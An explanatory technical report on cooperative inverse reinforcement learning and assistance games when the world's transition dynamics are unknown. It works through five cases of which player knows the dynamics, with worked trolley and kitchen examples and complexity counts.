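# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning when the transition dynamics are unknown

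## The cooperative game, its reduction to a single decision problem, and the assumption of known dynamics

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that assists a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. It is a two-player game in which a human H and a robot R share a reward function that only H knows. R has to infer the function from what H does. H gains whenever R infers correctly, so she has a reason to act in ways that are easy to interpret. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the game as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine's actions to serve the values of the people around it.

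In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which is older and simpler, an algorithm watches an expert and infers the reward function that the expert's behaviour maximises. A robot that simply adopts the reward it infers from someone's morning routine will try to get coffee for itself. In CIRL the robot always aims to maximise H's reward, so it should learn from the routine to have H's coffee ready. Many later papers call the same model an "assistance game", but Dylan Hadfield-Menell himself described CIRL more narrowly on the podcast AXRP, as the simplest base case of an assistance game and a minimal extension of the standard planning model to two players.

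The best-known result about CIRL reduces the two-player game to a planning problem for one imaginary decision-maker. It assumes that both players know how the world responds to their actions. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen doesn't know this, and a person who has just moved in may not either. To see what changes without this knowledge, we can go through the original game and identify each place where a solver relies on it.

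### The planning models underneath

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes one agent acting in a world it fully observes. For a cook who wants tomato soup, the state is the ingredients ready on the counter, and an action is preparing one more. The transition dynamics are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and the action. For example, a tin of tomatoes may turn out to be empty. A reward function scores the result. A solution is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually discounted.

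In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot observe part of the state. For example, a kitchen helper may see the counter but not know whether the household wants soup or a sandwich. The helper plans using a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden part of the state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. It can act optimally using only its current belief, without remembering past actions and observations.

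In a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), several agents have a common reward and private observations. For example, two cooks in separate rooms might each see a different counter. They agree on their policies in advance and then cannot talk. One cook's best action depends on what the other has seen, on what the other thinks the first has seen, and so on.

### The game

A CIRL game is a tuple

$$M=\langle \mathcal S,\{\mathcal A^H,\mathcal A^R\},T,\{\Theta,r\},P_0,\gamma\rangle .$$

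(The reward function gets a small $r$, because R already names the robot.) Its parts are:

- $\mathcal S$, the set of world states $s$. In the kitchen, how much of each ingredient stands ready.
- $\mathcal A^H$ and $\mathcal A^R$, the actions open to H and to R. The two sets can differ.
- $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$, the transition dynamics: the probability of each next world state, given the current one and both players' actions.
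- $\Theta$, the set of possible reward parameters θ. The true θ never changes during the game, and only H observes it. In the kitchen, θ is the recipe.
- $r(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, the reward function, which gives a number for each state, pair of actions and reward parameter.
- $P_0(s_0,\theta)$, the joint distribution from which chance draws the starting state and the reward parameter.
- $\gamma\in[0,1]$, the discount factor.

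The game starts by drawing $(s_0,\theta)$ from $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only H sees θ. At each step, both players observe the current state $s_t$ and choose their actions simultaneously. Both receive the reward, each sees the other's action, and $T$ generates the next state. In some versions, the players alternate instead. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a version in which H moves first at each step and R sees her move before choosing its own.

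R is scored on the reward but does not observe it. Its policy $\pi^R:[\mathcal A^H\times\mathcal A^R\times\mathcal S]^*\to\mathcal A^R$ maps the history of states and actions to an action. H's policy takes the same history plus θ. If R could observe the reward, it could learn θ by trying actions and seeing their rewards, and H's behaviour would matter far less as evidence.

Solving the game means computing the policy pair $(\pi^H,\pi^R)$ with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this pair as the best that H and R could do if they coordinated perfectly before H observed θ.

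### One coordinator in place of two players

A CIRL game has the form of a Dec-POMDP, since H holds information that R lacks. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that general Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for them take doubly exponential time. CIRL avoids this difficulty through a method that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis published in 2013. They replace the players with a coordinator, an imaginary single planner who sees only what every player sees. The right action for H depends on θ, which the coordinator doesn't know, so the coordinator gives H a prescription, a rule $\delta:\Theta\to\mathcal A^H$ that assigns an action to every reward parameter H might hold.

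One step of the coordinator's problem runs like this. Given the state $s$ and a belief $b$ over θ, the coordinator picks a prescription δ for H and a plain action $a^R$ for R. H looks up her own θ in the prescription and plays $a^H=\delta(\theta)$. Everyone sees $a^H$, and the coordinator strikes out every θ for which the prescription named some other action:

$$b'(\theta)\;\propto\; b(\theta)\,\mathbf 1[\delta(\theta)=a^H].$$

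In an example from *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the recipes are a sandwich (two bread, one meat) and tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). Suppose the prescription is that H takes tomatoes if she wants soup and bread if she wants a sandwich. R can then identify the recipe from one move. If H takes bread, R can conclude that she wants a sandwich, even though the soup also needs bread, because under this prescription she would have taken tomatoes if she wanted soup.

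Bayes' rule would also multiply the right-hand side of that update by $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$, the probability of the observed next state, but this factor cancels because $T$ doesn't depend on θ. When the dynamics are known, R therefore learns about the reward from H's actions and from any information the starting state provides through $P_0$, but not from the state transitions.

Written out for the coordinator, the usual POMDP recursion is

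$$V(s,b)=\max_{\delta,\,a^R}\sum_{\theta}b(\theta)\Big[r(s,\delta(\theta),a^R;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,\delta(\theta),a^R)\,V(s',b')\Big],$$

where $b'$ is the updated belief after H plays $\delta(\theta)$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the exact equivalence in their Theorem 1. For every CIRL game there is a single-agent POMDP with a hidden state space of size $|\mathcal S|\cdot|\Theta|$, and for every policy pair in the game some policy in the POMDP earns the same sum of discounted rewards. The proof shows that the coordinator and the two players can simulate each other. R has no private information, so the coordinator can run R's policy and output R's action, and R can run the coordinator's policy. The coordinator reproduces H's behavior after a public history $h$ by issuing the prescription $\delta(\theta)=\pi^H(\theta;h)$. H can run the coordinator's policy to obtain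 the prescription and apply it to her θ.

An optimal POMDP policy needs only a belief. As a corollary, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and R's belief about θ, with H's policy also depending on θ itself. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, attribute to the 2016 paper the stronger claim that H has an optimal policy conditioned on $s$ and θ alone. That claim omits R's belief, which is what gives H a reason to teach. She puts effort into an informative action while R is still in doubt, and stops once R knows the recipe.

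A CIRL game is much easier to solve than a general Dec-POMDP, where each agent keeps collecting private observations and the coordinator's hidden state has to include every agent's whole observation history. In a CIRL game, the only private information is θ, which H receives before the first move, so the hidden part of the problem stays the same size however long the game lasts. Both agents observe everything that happens afterwards, so H can compute R's belief exactly without having to guess what R has seen.

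The coordinator chooses among $|\mathcal A^R|\cdot|\mathcal A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ actions at each step, a number exponential in $|\Theta|$. With three ingredients and the option of doing nothing, each player in the kitchen has four actions, so two recipes give $4^2=16$ prescriptions and $16\times4=64$ coordinator actions. (The thesis prints 32, evidently a slip.) *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the exponential factor by using H's full information, which she no longer has if she is unsure of the dynamics.

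Computing an optimal pair of policies does not guarantee a robot that works well with real people, because the reduction plans for both players and nobody can program H. Hadfield-Menell constructs games in which two policies are best responses to each other but do worse than the best pair. He also notes that a game can have several optimal pairs in which R interprets the same behaviour in opposite ways. A robot from one such pair and a human from another would do badly together, so the coordinator's value is best treated as an upper bound on what the team can achieve.

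### Fixing the human's policy

An older and more modest approach treats H as part of the environment. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defined the hidden-goal MDP, in which an assistant watches a person pursue a goal that the assistant can't observe. The person's policy is given as a distribution over actions for each state and goal, and it need not be optimal. The assistant then faces a POMDP over pairs of state and goal, with the state visible and the goal hidden and constant. The motivating cases were desktop assistants that find files and smart homes that open doors and switch on appliances.

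For CIRL, Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that the best response to any fixed human policy is the solution of a single-agent POMDP, which they call an assistance POMDP. R alone plans. The update becomes

$$b'(\theta)\;\propto\; b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta),$$

and R maximises over its own actions only, averaging over H's. The policy $\pi^H$ has taken the place of the prescription as the thing that gives H's actions their meaning, and this time it is an input to the problem.

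H no longer adapts to R, so the team loses any benefit from her teaching. An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how large this loss can be. H makes two office supplies, choosing any mix of paperclips and staples, and then R makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose θ is 0.49. If H ignores R, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and R, assuming she is an expert who cares only about immediate reward, makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she earns 1.00, and R makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers her immediate reward by 0.02 but raises the reward from R's production by 4.1. Under the optimal pair of policies, H makes one of each for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas the expert does so only when θ is one half.

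In the kitchen example, Hadfield-Menell compared a robot that follows the optimal CIRL solution with one that assumes H picks ingredients as if she were cooking alone. H and the first robot always made the right dish, while the second robot failed up to half the time. In one solution, H does nothing on her first turn if she wants a sandwich. This would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but R can infer that she wants a sandwich because she would have taken tomatoes for soup.

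A robot R that models H as an expert acting alone can also fail to overcome a wrong prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider two target shapes for a block structure, where one placement is the only good move for the true shape and one of two equally good moves for the other. If R starts with belief $b$ in the true shape and sees that placement, its belief rises to at most $2b/(1+b)$, even if it takes H to be perfectly rational. If $b$ is below one third, the updated belief is still below one half, and R builds the wrong shape whatever H does.

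The advantage of fixing the human model is that the problem scales. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in a Minecraft-like world with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, using a human model learned by imitation. In simulation, the assistant reduced the human model's placing and breaking actions from about 200 to 158 and built about 27% of the goal structure. I think this is evidence that large assistance POMDPs are workable, but the assistant was trained in a simulator, which supplies as many samples from $T$ as training needs.

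### Where the solution uses the transition dynamics

$T$ is one symbol in the tuple, and the definitions of 2025 and 2026 carry it over unchanged. A solver calls on it for three separate jobs:

1. **Predicting the next state.** The coordinator, or R planning alone, needs $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$ to know which states can follow a pair of actions and how likely each one is.
2. **Explaining H's action.** R interprets what H does by asking what she would have done under each θ, and that depends on what she expects her actions to bring about. In the model of a solitary expert that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use, the probability that H picks an action grows exponentially with the action's value under θ, and a single parameter sets how reliably she picks good ones. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over next states drawn from $T$.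 In the coordinator's version the dependence sits inside the maximisation over δ: a different $T$ can make a different prescription optimal, and the same action then means something else.
3. **Valuing the future.** $V(s',b')$ is itself the result of planning from $s'$ onwards, with $T$ at every later step. An error in $T$ that hardly matters for one move can add up over a long plan.

The second role of $T$ is easy to miss because $T$ cancels out of the belief update as direct evidence about θ. It still enters the likelihood of H's action, unless someone supplies $\pi^H$ directly, for example as a human model learned by imitation. Even then, the people who produced the training data acted on some idea of how their world worked.

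It is reasonable to concentrate on θ and take $T$ as given. Hadfield-Menell points out that the variables of the environment are identifiable from unlimited data, while a person's goal is not identifiable without some assumption linking goals to behaviour. But R has to act on limited data. Fern and colleagues already allowed for an assistant that keeps learning its model of the environment, the person or both, and noted that each improved model has to be solved afresh.

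### Why the unknown dynamics cannot just join the state

Let the dynamics depend on a fixed parameter ω, so that the transition probabilities become $T_\omega(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$. In the kitchen, ω might be whether the left ring of the hob heats fast or slowly. A familiar trick in planning is to fold an unknown constant into the state. Define the enlarged state $\tilde s=(s,\omega)$ and let ω stay put from step to step:

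$$\tilde T\big((s',\omega')\mid(s,\omega),a^H,a^R\big)=T_\omega(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\mathbf 1[\omega'=\omega].$$

This is algebraically valid, since the new process is Markov and $\tilde T$ is fully known. In a CIRL game, though, both players observe the current world state at every step. If the speed of the hob were part of $\mathcal S$, H and R would observe it before the first move, and the dynamics would again be known.

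ω also does not fit into $\Theta$ as the definition stands. H would then know ω, which may be false, and the tuple's $T$ does not take a reward parameter as an argument. (The hidden-goal MDP does let transitions depend on the goal.) Keeping ω in the state but hidden changes the definition of the game, and Theorem 1 no longer applies as stated, because its proof relies on θ being the only thing the players do not both observe.

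These steps follow from the definitions and need no new theorem, but they do require a wider class of games. The Berkeley dissertation *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability* describes one, the partially observable assistance game, in which H and R may each see only part of the physical state. An unknown ω fits naturally into this game as a part of the state that never changes. The modeller still has to specify which player, if either, observes ω.

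## Deciding who knows the dynamics, and what the reduction becomes in each case

The simplest way to add an unknown dynamics parameter ω to a CIRL game is to treat it like θ. Chance draws it before the first move, and it never changes. The prior $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ becomes $P_0(s_0,\theta,\omega)$, $T_\omega$ replaces $T$, and the rest of the tuple is unchanged. The modeller must then specify who knows ω. It may be that neither player observes it, only H does, only R does, each player receives private evidence about it during play, or H is certain of something false about it. The coordinator's problem differs across these five cases, and the coordinator argument fails in the last.

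*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) traces this device to Harsanyi's 1967 work on players who are unsure which game they are in. A chance move at the start draws everything unknown from a prior shared by all players, and each player then learns only a private part of the draw, called that player's type. In an ordinary CIRL game, H's type is θ and R has no type.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) still assume that H and R share a prior, which is why either player in their game can compute R's belief. This assumption is stronger once the prior includes ω, because H and R must then also agree on how likely each possible set of dynamics is.

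All five cases can use the same small example, a serving trolley on a kitchen floor of 25 tiles. At each step, H and R can each push the trolley in one of four directions or wait, so each has five actions. H wants the trolley in one of the four corners, specified by θ. The parameter ω specifies whether the wheels roll straight, stick, or drift to the right. Four goals is typical in this literature, since Laidlaw and colleagues count around ten or fewer reward parameters in the small gridworld games before theirs.

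If both players know the wheels, the coordinator's POMDP has $25\times4=100$ states. These are usually called hidden states, although everyone can see which tile the trolley is on. Each of H's prescriptions assigns one of five actions to each of the four corners she might want, so she has $5^4=625$ of them. R has five actions, which makes 3,125 joint prescriptions at each step.

### The theorem underneath

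The coordinator comes from control theory. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012), the preprint of the 2013 paper that CIRL's Theorem 1 builds on, introduces it with a one-shot problem. Two controllers both see a common bit, and each also sees a private bit and has to output a bit. A controller can face four combinations of common and private bit, so it has $2^4=16$ strategies, and a brute-force search has to evaluate $16^2=256$ pairs. A coordinator who sees only the common bit can instead give each controller a prescription, which is a function from its private bit to its output. There are four such functions, so there are 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of the common bit. The coordinator can search each set of 16 separately, so 32 evaluations are enough.

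The general model runs over many steps. Each controller has a current observation, a local memory of its own past, and access to a shared memory that never loses anything. After acting, each controller sends a fixed part of what it knows to the shared memory. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Introduce a coordinator who sees only the shared memory and gives every controller a prescription from its private information to an action.
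2. Show that the coordinator faces a POMDP. The hidden state consists of the system's state together with all the private observations and local memories, and each new observation is whatever has just entered the shared memory.
3. Apply the standard POMDP results, which give an optimal plan that depends only on the coordinator's belief and a recursion for computing it.
4. Show that the coordinator and the controllers can imitate each other at equal cost, as in the proof for CIRL.
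5. Translate the result back. Some optimal strategy for each controller depends only on its own private information and on the common belief.

The theorem assumes a known law of motion, but it still applies here because ω can be included in the system's state, which becomes $X_t=(s_t,\theta,\omega)$ and moves by a known law. Unlike the definition of a CIRL game, the theorem's model allows part of the state to be hidden from everyone. It also lets controllers share different information, so H can keep θ private while R shares all its information.

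In the multi-step model, a current observation reaches the shared memory only after the controllers have acted, but in CIRL both players see $s_t$ before they move. The coordinator can therefore look at $s_t$ first and choose prescriptions for that tile alone, just as the coordinator in the one-shot problem looks at the common bit. Otherwise, a prescription for H would have to cover all 100 combinations of tile and corner.

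None of the papers discussed here applies the theorem to a CIRL game with unknown dynamics. The results for the first three cases below are derived from the theorem in this report, and the counts are calculated from those results.

### Case 1: neither player knows ω

H has just moved in, R is new, and neither has pushed the trolley yet, so neither knows how it moves. Both will see every push and every tile the trolley reaches. As before, H's only private information is θ, and R has none.

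A prescription is therefore still a rule $\delta:\Theta\to\mathcal A^H$. From hidden state $(s,\theta,\omega)$, after the coordinator picks δ and $a^R$, the next hidden state is $(s',\theta,\omega)$ with probability $T_\omega(s'\mid s,\delta(\theta),a^R)$, and the coordinator observes $s'$ and H's action. The proof of CIRL's Theorem 1 goes through almost word for word, because $\pi^H$ cannot depend on something H doesn't know and both players still see everything the coordinator sees. The recursion becomes

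$$V(s,b)=\max_{\delta,\,a^R}\sum_{\theta,\omega}b(\theta,\omega)\Big[r(s,\delta(\theta),a^R;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_\omega(s'\mid s,\delta(\theta),a^R)\,V(s',b')\Big],$$

where $b'$ is the belief over pairs (θ, ω) after Bayes' rule.

The number of hidden states rises to $|\mathcal S|\cdot|\Theta|\cdot|\Omega|$, which is 300 for the trolley, but the number of joint prescriptions stays at 3,125 even if there are infinitely many candidate dynamics. This matters when the unknown is a whole table of transition probabilities, which solvers often track with Dirichlet counts, rather than a choice among three kinds of wheel.

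Without H, the game reduces to a familiar single-agent problem. Garrido-Merchán starts from a family of MDPs with a fixed hidden index and adds the index to the hidden state. This gives a POMDP whose belief version is the Bayes-adaptive model, a match he calls a matter of definition, not a theorem. The two-player derivation takes slightly more work because it must also show that H's prescription cannot depend on ω, which she does not know.

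H and R may still hold different beliefs about the wheels in this case. Suppose the prior links θ and ω because households that want the trolley by the garden door also tend to have grit in the wheels. H knows where she wants the trolley, so she has a better idea of the wheels than R does. The reduction still holds, because H's extra knowledge about ω comes entirely from θ, which the prescription already takes as its input.

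### Case 2: H knows ω

Now suppose that H has lived with the trolley for years. Her type is the pair (θ, ω), a prescription is a rule $\delta:\Theta\times\Omega\to\mathcal A^H$, and the same argument works with the pair in place of θ. The hidden state space still has 300 elements. The coordinator, however, now chooses among

$$|\mathcal A^H|^{|\Theta||\Omega|}\cdot|\mathcal A^R|=5^{12}\cdot5=1{,}220{,}703{,}125$$

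joint prescriptions at every step, because it has to name an action for each of the twelve combinations of corner and wheels.

H's actions also become harder to interpret. With four corners and five actions, H can show R exactly which corner H wants with a single push. With twelve types and five actions, some push must leave at least three types possible. Two pushes could in principle distinguish all twelve, but H would often waste moves by using them to signal how the wheels behave, since R can learn that by watching the trolley roll.

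A more troublesome change is that θ and ω become dependent in R's belief when H knows the wheels. When neither player knows the wheels, H's push is evidence about θ and the trolley's movement is evidence about ω, so the two stay independent in the coordinator's belief if the prior treats them as independent. When H knows the wheels, her push is evidence about both. A push to the left may mean that she wants the trolley on the left, or that she is correcting for a drift to the right. After seeing the push, R can no longer store its beliefs about her goal and the wheels separately.

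A solver need not list a billion prescriptions one at a time. Malik and colleagues' shortcut relies on H having full information, which H again has in this case, so it should carry over. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) avoids the listing in a different way, for a repeated assistance game. It recasts the search for a joint policy as choosing a set of items with diminishing returns, and gives efficient algorithms by which the human and the assistant can each learn a near-optimal policy.

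### Case 3: R knows ω and H does not

The manufacturer has tested the wheels and stored the result in R, while H has never touched the trolley. Both players now have a type, so the coordinator needs two prescriptions, $\delta^H:\Theta\to\mathcal A^H$ and $\delta^R:\Omega\to\mathcal A^R$. There are 300 hidden states again, and the number of joint prescriptions is

$$|\mathcal A^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|\mathcal A^R|^{|\Omega|}=5^4\cdot5^3=78{,}125.$$

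This is far below the count when H knows both θ and ω, although the two players together have the same information in either case. The exponents multiply when one player knows both θ and ω, but only add when each player knows one of them.

By CIRL's corollary, the state and R's belief about θ are enough for an optimal pair of policies. They are not enough here, because H can also learn about the world from R's actions, just as R learns about H's goal from hers. By the last step of Nayyar and colleagues' proof, H's action can depend on θ and the common belief, and R's action on ω and the common belief.

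Suppose that H, on her own, would waste five pushes before realising that the wheels stick. Let R's prescription be to wait one step if the wheels stick and to push otherwise. If R waits, H learns that the wheels stick after losing only one step. If R pushes, she can rule out sticking wheels without losing any. With the three kinds of wheel equally likely, the rule saves $(5-1)/3=4/3$ steps on average. This saving depends on H knowing both that R knows about the wheels and how R would behave in each case. A real person who mistakes the pause for a software fault gets no benefit from it.

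### What the extra knowledge can be worth

The values of the first three cases have a simple order, which also follows from the definitions. A player who knows ω can always act as if she didn't, so an optimal team cannot lose when one of its members learns it. It also cannot lose if the second member then learns it too. If both know ω, they are playing an ordinary CIRL game with dynamics $T_\omega$, whose value we can call $V_\omega$. Writing $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$ for the values of the three cases,

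$$V_1\;\le\;V_2,\,V_3\;\le\;\sum_\omega P_0(\omega)\,V_\omega .$$

Computing both bounds in this inequality takes comparatively little work. The lower bound involves 300 hidden states and 3,125 joint prescriptions, and the upper bound involves three ordinary CIRL games of 100 hidden states each. If the bounds are close together, private knowledge of the wheels helps the team little, and the designer can use the case 1 solution even when H or R knows ω. If they are far apart, it may be easier to have the knowledgeable player announce ω than to compute how the players should hint at it. For example, if R's display shows "wheels stick", case 3 becomes a game with known dynamics.

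This ordering holds for teams that follow an optimal joint plan, but a real person may not do better with a robot that knows more.

### Case 4: each player gathers private evidence about ω

Often neither player knows ω at the start, and they learn about it in different ways, R from a force sensor in its gripper and H from the feel of the handle. Goldman and Zilberstein's running example is similar. Two rovers must meet on a grid without seeing each other, and in the harder version, terrain that neither can observe affects where each move takes them. In their *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2004), an agent's policy maps the whole sequence of its own observations to an action, because any earlier observation may matter.

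In this case the problem becomes too large to handle. Suppose that before each move, each player privately feels the trolley run either smooth or rough. Before the first move, H can be in $4\times2=8$ private situations and R in 2, so there are $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ joint prescriptions. Before the second move, H can be in 16 and R in 4, so there are $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion. Before the third, there are $5^{40}$, or about $9\times10^{27}$.

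Nayyar and colleagues' theorem still applies, since their model allows local memories that keep everything. But the coordinator's hidden state now includes both players' private histories, so the problem is again a general Dec-POMDP. Garrido-Merchán points out that this growth can't be avoided in general. Finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete and Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete. An efficient reduction from a Dec-POMDP to a reasonably sized POMDP would therefore make PSPACE and NEXP equal, and almost everyone believes they are different.

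Accurate private evidence can also be useless. In Garrido-Merchán's smallest example, a victim is behind one of two doors, and two rescuers each get a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. They score 10 if both choose the correct door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. If the penalty for choosing different doors is 2, each should follow their own signal, for an expected score of 5.36. If the penalty is 20, following the signals yields −0.4 on average, and the best plan is to ignore them and both go to a door agreed in advance, for an expected score of 0. A planner who saw both signals could expect to score 6 in either version. H and R face the same problem if each has a private hunch about which way the trolley drifts and pushing against each other would jam it.

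#### A close parallel: learning the reward in private

In the nearest published analogue, Chan's thesis *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2017), H has to learn her own preferences instead of the dynamics. Neither player knows θ at the start, and only H sees the reward after each step. In one example, R makes H tea or coffee each morning, or leaves her to make her own drink. The reward is 1 for the drink she prefers and 0 for the other, minus 0.1 if she makes it herself.

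If H knew her preference, R could wait a day, see what she made, and serve that from then on. When she doesn't know it, R would end up repeating a random choice, which earns 0.5 a day, whereas she reaches 0.9 if R never helps. Under the best plan, R serves a drink first so that H finds out what she likes. R then leaves her to make her own, which shows R what she has learned, and after the second day the team earns 1 a day.

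Chan notes that the CIRL reduction doesn't work here, because R has to keep a belief about H's belief about the reward. A coordinator still exists, but its hidden state has to include everything H has privately seen. Chan therefore restricts H to a limited internal memory $\phi\in\Phi$. At each step, H's rule maps her memory and latest reward to an action and a new memory. He proves that the game then reduces to a POMDP with $|\mathcal S|\cdot|\Theta|\cdot|\Phi|$ states.

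The same remedy also applies when the dynamics are unknown. Suppose that only H has private readings of the trolley, and that her memory has four settings, one for no opinion yet and one for each of the three kinds of wheel as her current favourite. With her latest smooth-or-rough reading included, there are $25\times4\times3\times4\times2=2{,}400$ hidden states, and this number no longer grows with time. But the number of prescriptions is still very large. Each prescription is a rule for H that assigns one of 20 pairs of action and new memory to each of 32 combinations of corner, memory and reading, so there are $20^{32}$ of them, more than $10^{41}$.

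Chan considers it unrealistic to model a person as coordinating optimally with an optimal robot. His second theorem fixes H's policy, including its memory updates, which leaves a POMDP of the same size in which the planner chooses only R's action. For the trolley, the planner then chooses among five actions instead of $10^{41}$ rules, but this requires a correct model of how H learns.

#### Sharing what each player has seen

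Communication can also keep the number of joint prescriptions from growing, and it works for both players' readings at once. Nayyar and colleagues' model includes a special case in which every observation reaches the shared memory after a fixed delay. If R displays each force reading after it moves, and H says what she felt, then only each player's newest reading is private, and the number of joint prescriptions stays at 9,765,625 however long the game lasts.

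This saving depends on automatic sharing. If each message carries a penalty and the players must decide when to speak, Goldman and Zilberstein find that adding communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged for every class of problem they study. They also find that messages containing only the players' observations are enough for optimal control.

### Case 5: H is mistaken about ω

H is certain that the wheels roll straight, but they drift. The coordinator argument does not work here, because the coordinator maximises expected reward under a single prior. H would reject its prescriptions because they would be bad plans under her beliefs.

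*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies this disagreement. A human and an AI have the same reward function but different transition models. The AI's model is correct, and the AI also knows the human's model. In the paper's example, the driver of a self-driving car overestimates the risk of rare events and takes the wheel when she shouldn't. The AI commits to a policy at the start, and the human then plays the best response to it under her own model. Since both know the reward, this setting isolates disagreement about the dynamics, which CIRL leaves out.

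Two players who share a reward function can still rank the same plans differently, because each player's payoff is an expectation under that player's model of the dynamics. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that any two-player stochastic game, including games with directly opposed interests, can be rewritten in polynomial time as a game in which the players share a reward function but have different models. Planning for two players who want the same thing but disagree about the dynamics can therefore be as hard as planning for two players who want different things. Finding the best policy for the AI to commit to is NP-hard, and that policy may have to depend on which states the players visited earlier.

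They also bound the harm from ignoring the disagreement. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the AI's and the human's transition models, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. An AI that plans as if the human shared its model falls short of the jointly optimal value by at most

$$\frac{2\,\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_1}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where the norm is the largest difference between the two next-state distributions over all states and actions. With $\gamma=0.9$ the bound is 200 times that difference, and since no policy can earn more than 10 in total, it is informative only for differences below 0.05. The norm can be as large as 2. The bound is reassuring about a human who is slightly wrong, and it has nothing to say about one who expects true wheels and gets a strong drift.

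Knowing the human's model can make a large difference. An internship report written with the same team, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Helper-AI Design* (Duroselle, 2017), gives a two-state example in which the players receive a reward of 1 whenever they are in the good state. The human wrongly believes that the AI's actions have no effect, so her policy is the same whatever the AI does. If the AI expects her to play the jointly optimal policy, the values are 0 from the bad state and 1 from the good one; if it allows for her mistake, they are 1.3 and 2.9. The team's paper gives an algorithm that works backwards from the last step. For each action the human might take, it looks for the best AI policy under the true model among those that make her prefer that action, then keeps the best of these policies. In simulated driving and foraging tasks where the human can override the AI but incurs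 a penalty for doing so, the paper reports a large gain over ignoring her error.

In CIRL, R must also be unsure about θ. If H follows a fixed policy that depends on the state, θ and the dynamics $\hat\omega$ she believes in, then R faces a single-agent POMDP, by the same reasoning as in Chan's second theorem. When R knows neither the wheels nor what H believes about them, the trolley POMDP has $25\times4\times3\times3=900$ hidden states and five actions. A human who responds to R's whole announced policy, as in the helper model, does not fit into this POMDP. Her current action depends on what R has committed to do later, so the current state and R's belief are not enough to predict it.

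Some later work uses fixed but fairly rich models of the human. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the AI's hidden state contains the person's distorted memory of past events and a fixed parameter that describes her, and the AI is penalized each time it intervenes. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) treats both the person's biases and her reward function as unknown. In its simulations of day-trip planning and stock management, an assistant that inferred and allowed for the biases did better than one that didn't.

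R may not need very accurate beliefs about the human's model of the world. *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier preprint on helper agents, reports experiments showing that the AI can still be a useful helper when these beliefs are inaccurate. But the simulated humans in those experiments act on a definite model of the world. Real people may not have one, and R then also has to work out how to infer such a person's reward from her actions, which is harder.

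### Finding the right case

A designer can usually tell which case an application falls under by asking a few questions. The order matters because an early answer can make the later ones irrelevant.

- **If H and R saw all the same evidence, would they agree about the world?** If not, there is no common prior, and R should plan against a model of H. A long habit formed on a different trolley is a typical reason for disagreement.
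- **Will either player learn things about the world during the task that the other can't see?** Sensors, touch and off-stage experience all count. If so, private histories will grow, and the next thing to ask is whether the players can simply report what they observe.
- **If someone announced ω just before the first move, who would learn something?** If both would, neither knows ω. If only R would, H knows it, and if only H would, R knows it. If the announcement is news to nobody, the game is ordinary CIRL.

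People get these questions wrong, so the table gives the trolley's counts alongside the behaviour that should make a designer doubt each choice.

| Modelled as | Hidden states | Choices per step | Behaviour that suggests a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics known to both | 100 | 3,125 | The trolley keeps landing on tiles that R thought unlikely |
| Neither knows ω | 300 | 3,125 | H corrects for a drift before anyone has moved the trolley |
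| H knows ω | 300 | 1,220,703,125 | H makes small trial pushes and watches what happens |
| R knows ω | 300 | 78,125 | H carries on as before when R signals a problem |
| Private evidence on both sides | grows each step | 9,765,625 at first, then growing | The shared history already predicts what both players do |
| H mistaken, with a fixed policy | 900 | 5 | H's errors shrink as she gains experience |

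The first of H's tell-tale behaviours can be turned into a proper test. If H really doesn't know ω and has no private evidence about it, her action can depend on it only through the shared history:

$$P(a^H\mid h,\theta,\omega)=P(a^H\mid h,\theta).$$

A designer can check this in trials by giving people the same goal, secretly changing the wheels, and comparing what they do after identical histories. First pushes are the easiest to compare because the trolley hasn't moved yet, so the shared history is the same for everyone. If the first pushes differ systematically with the wheels, H knows more than the model assumes.

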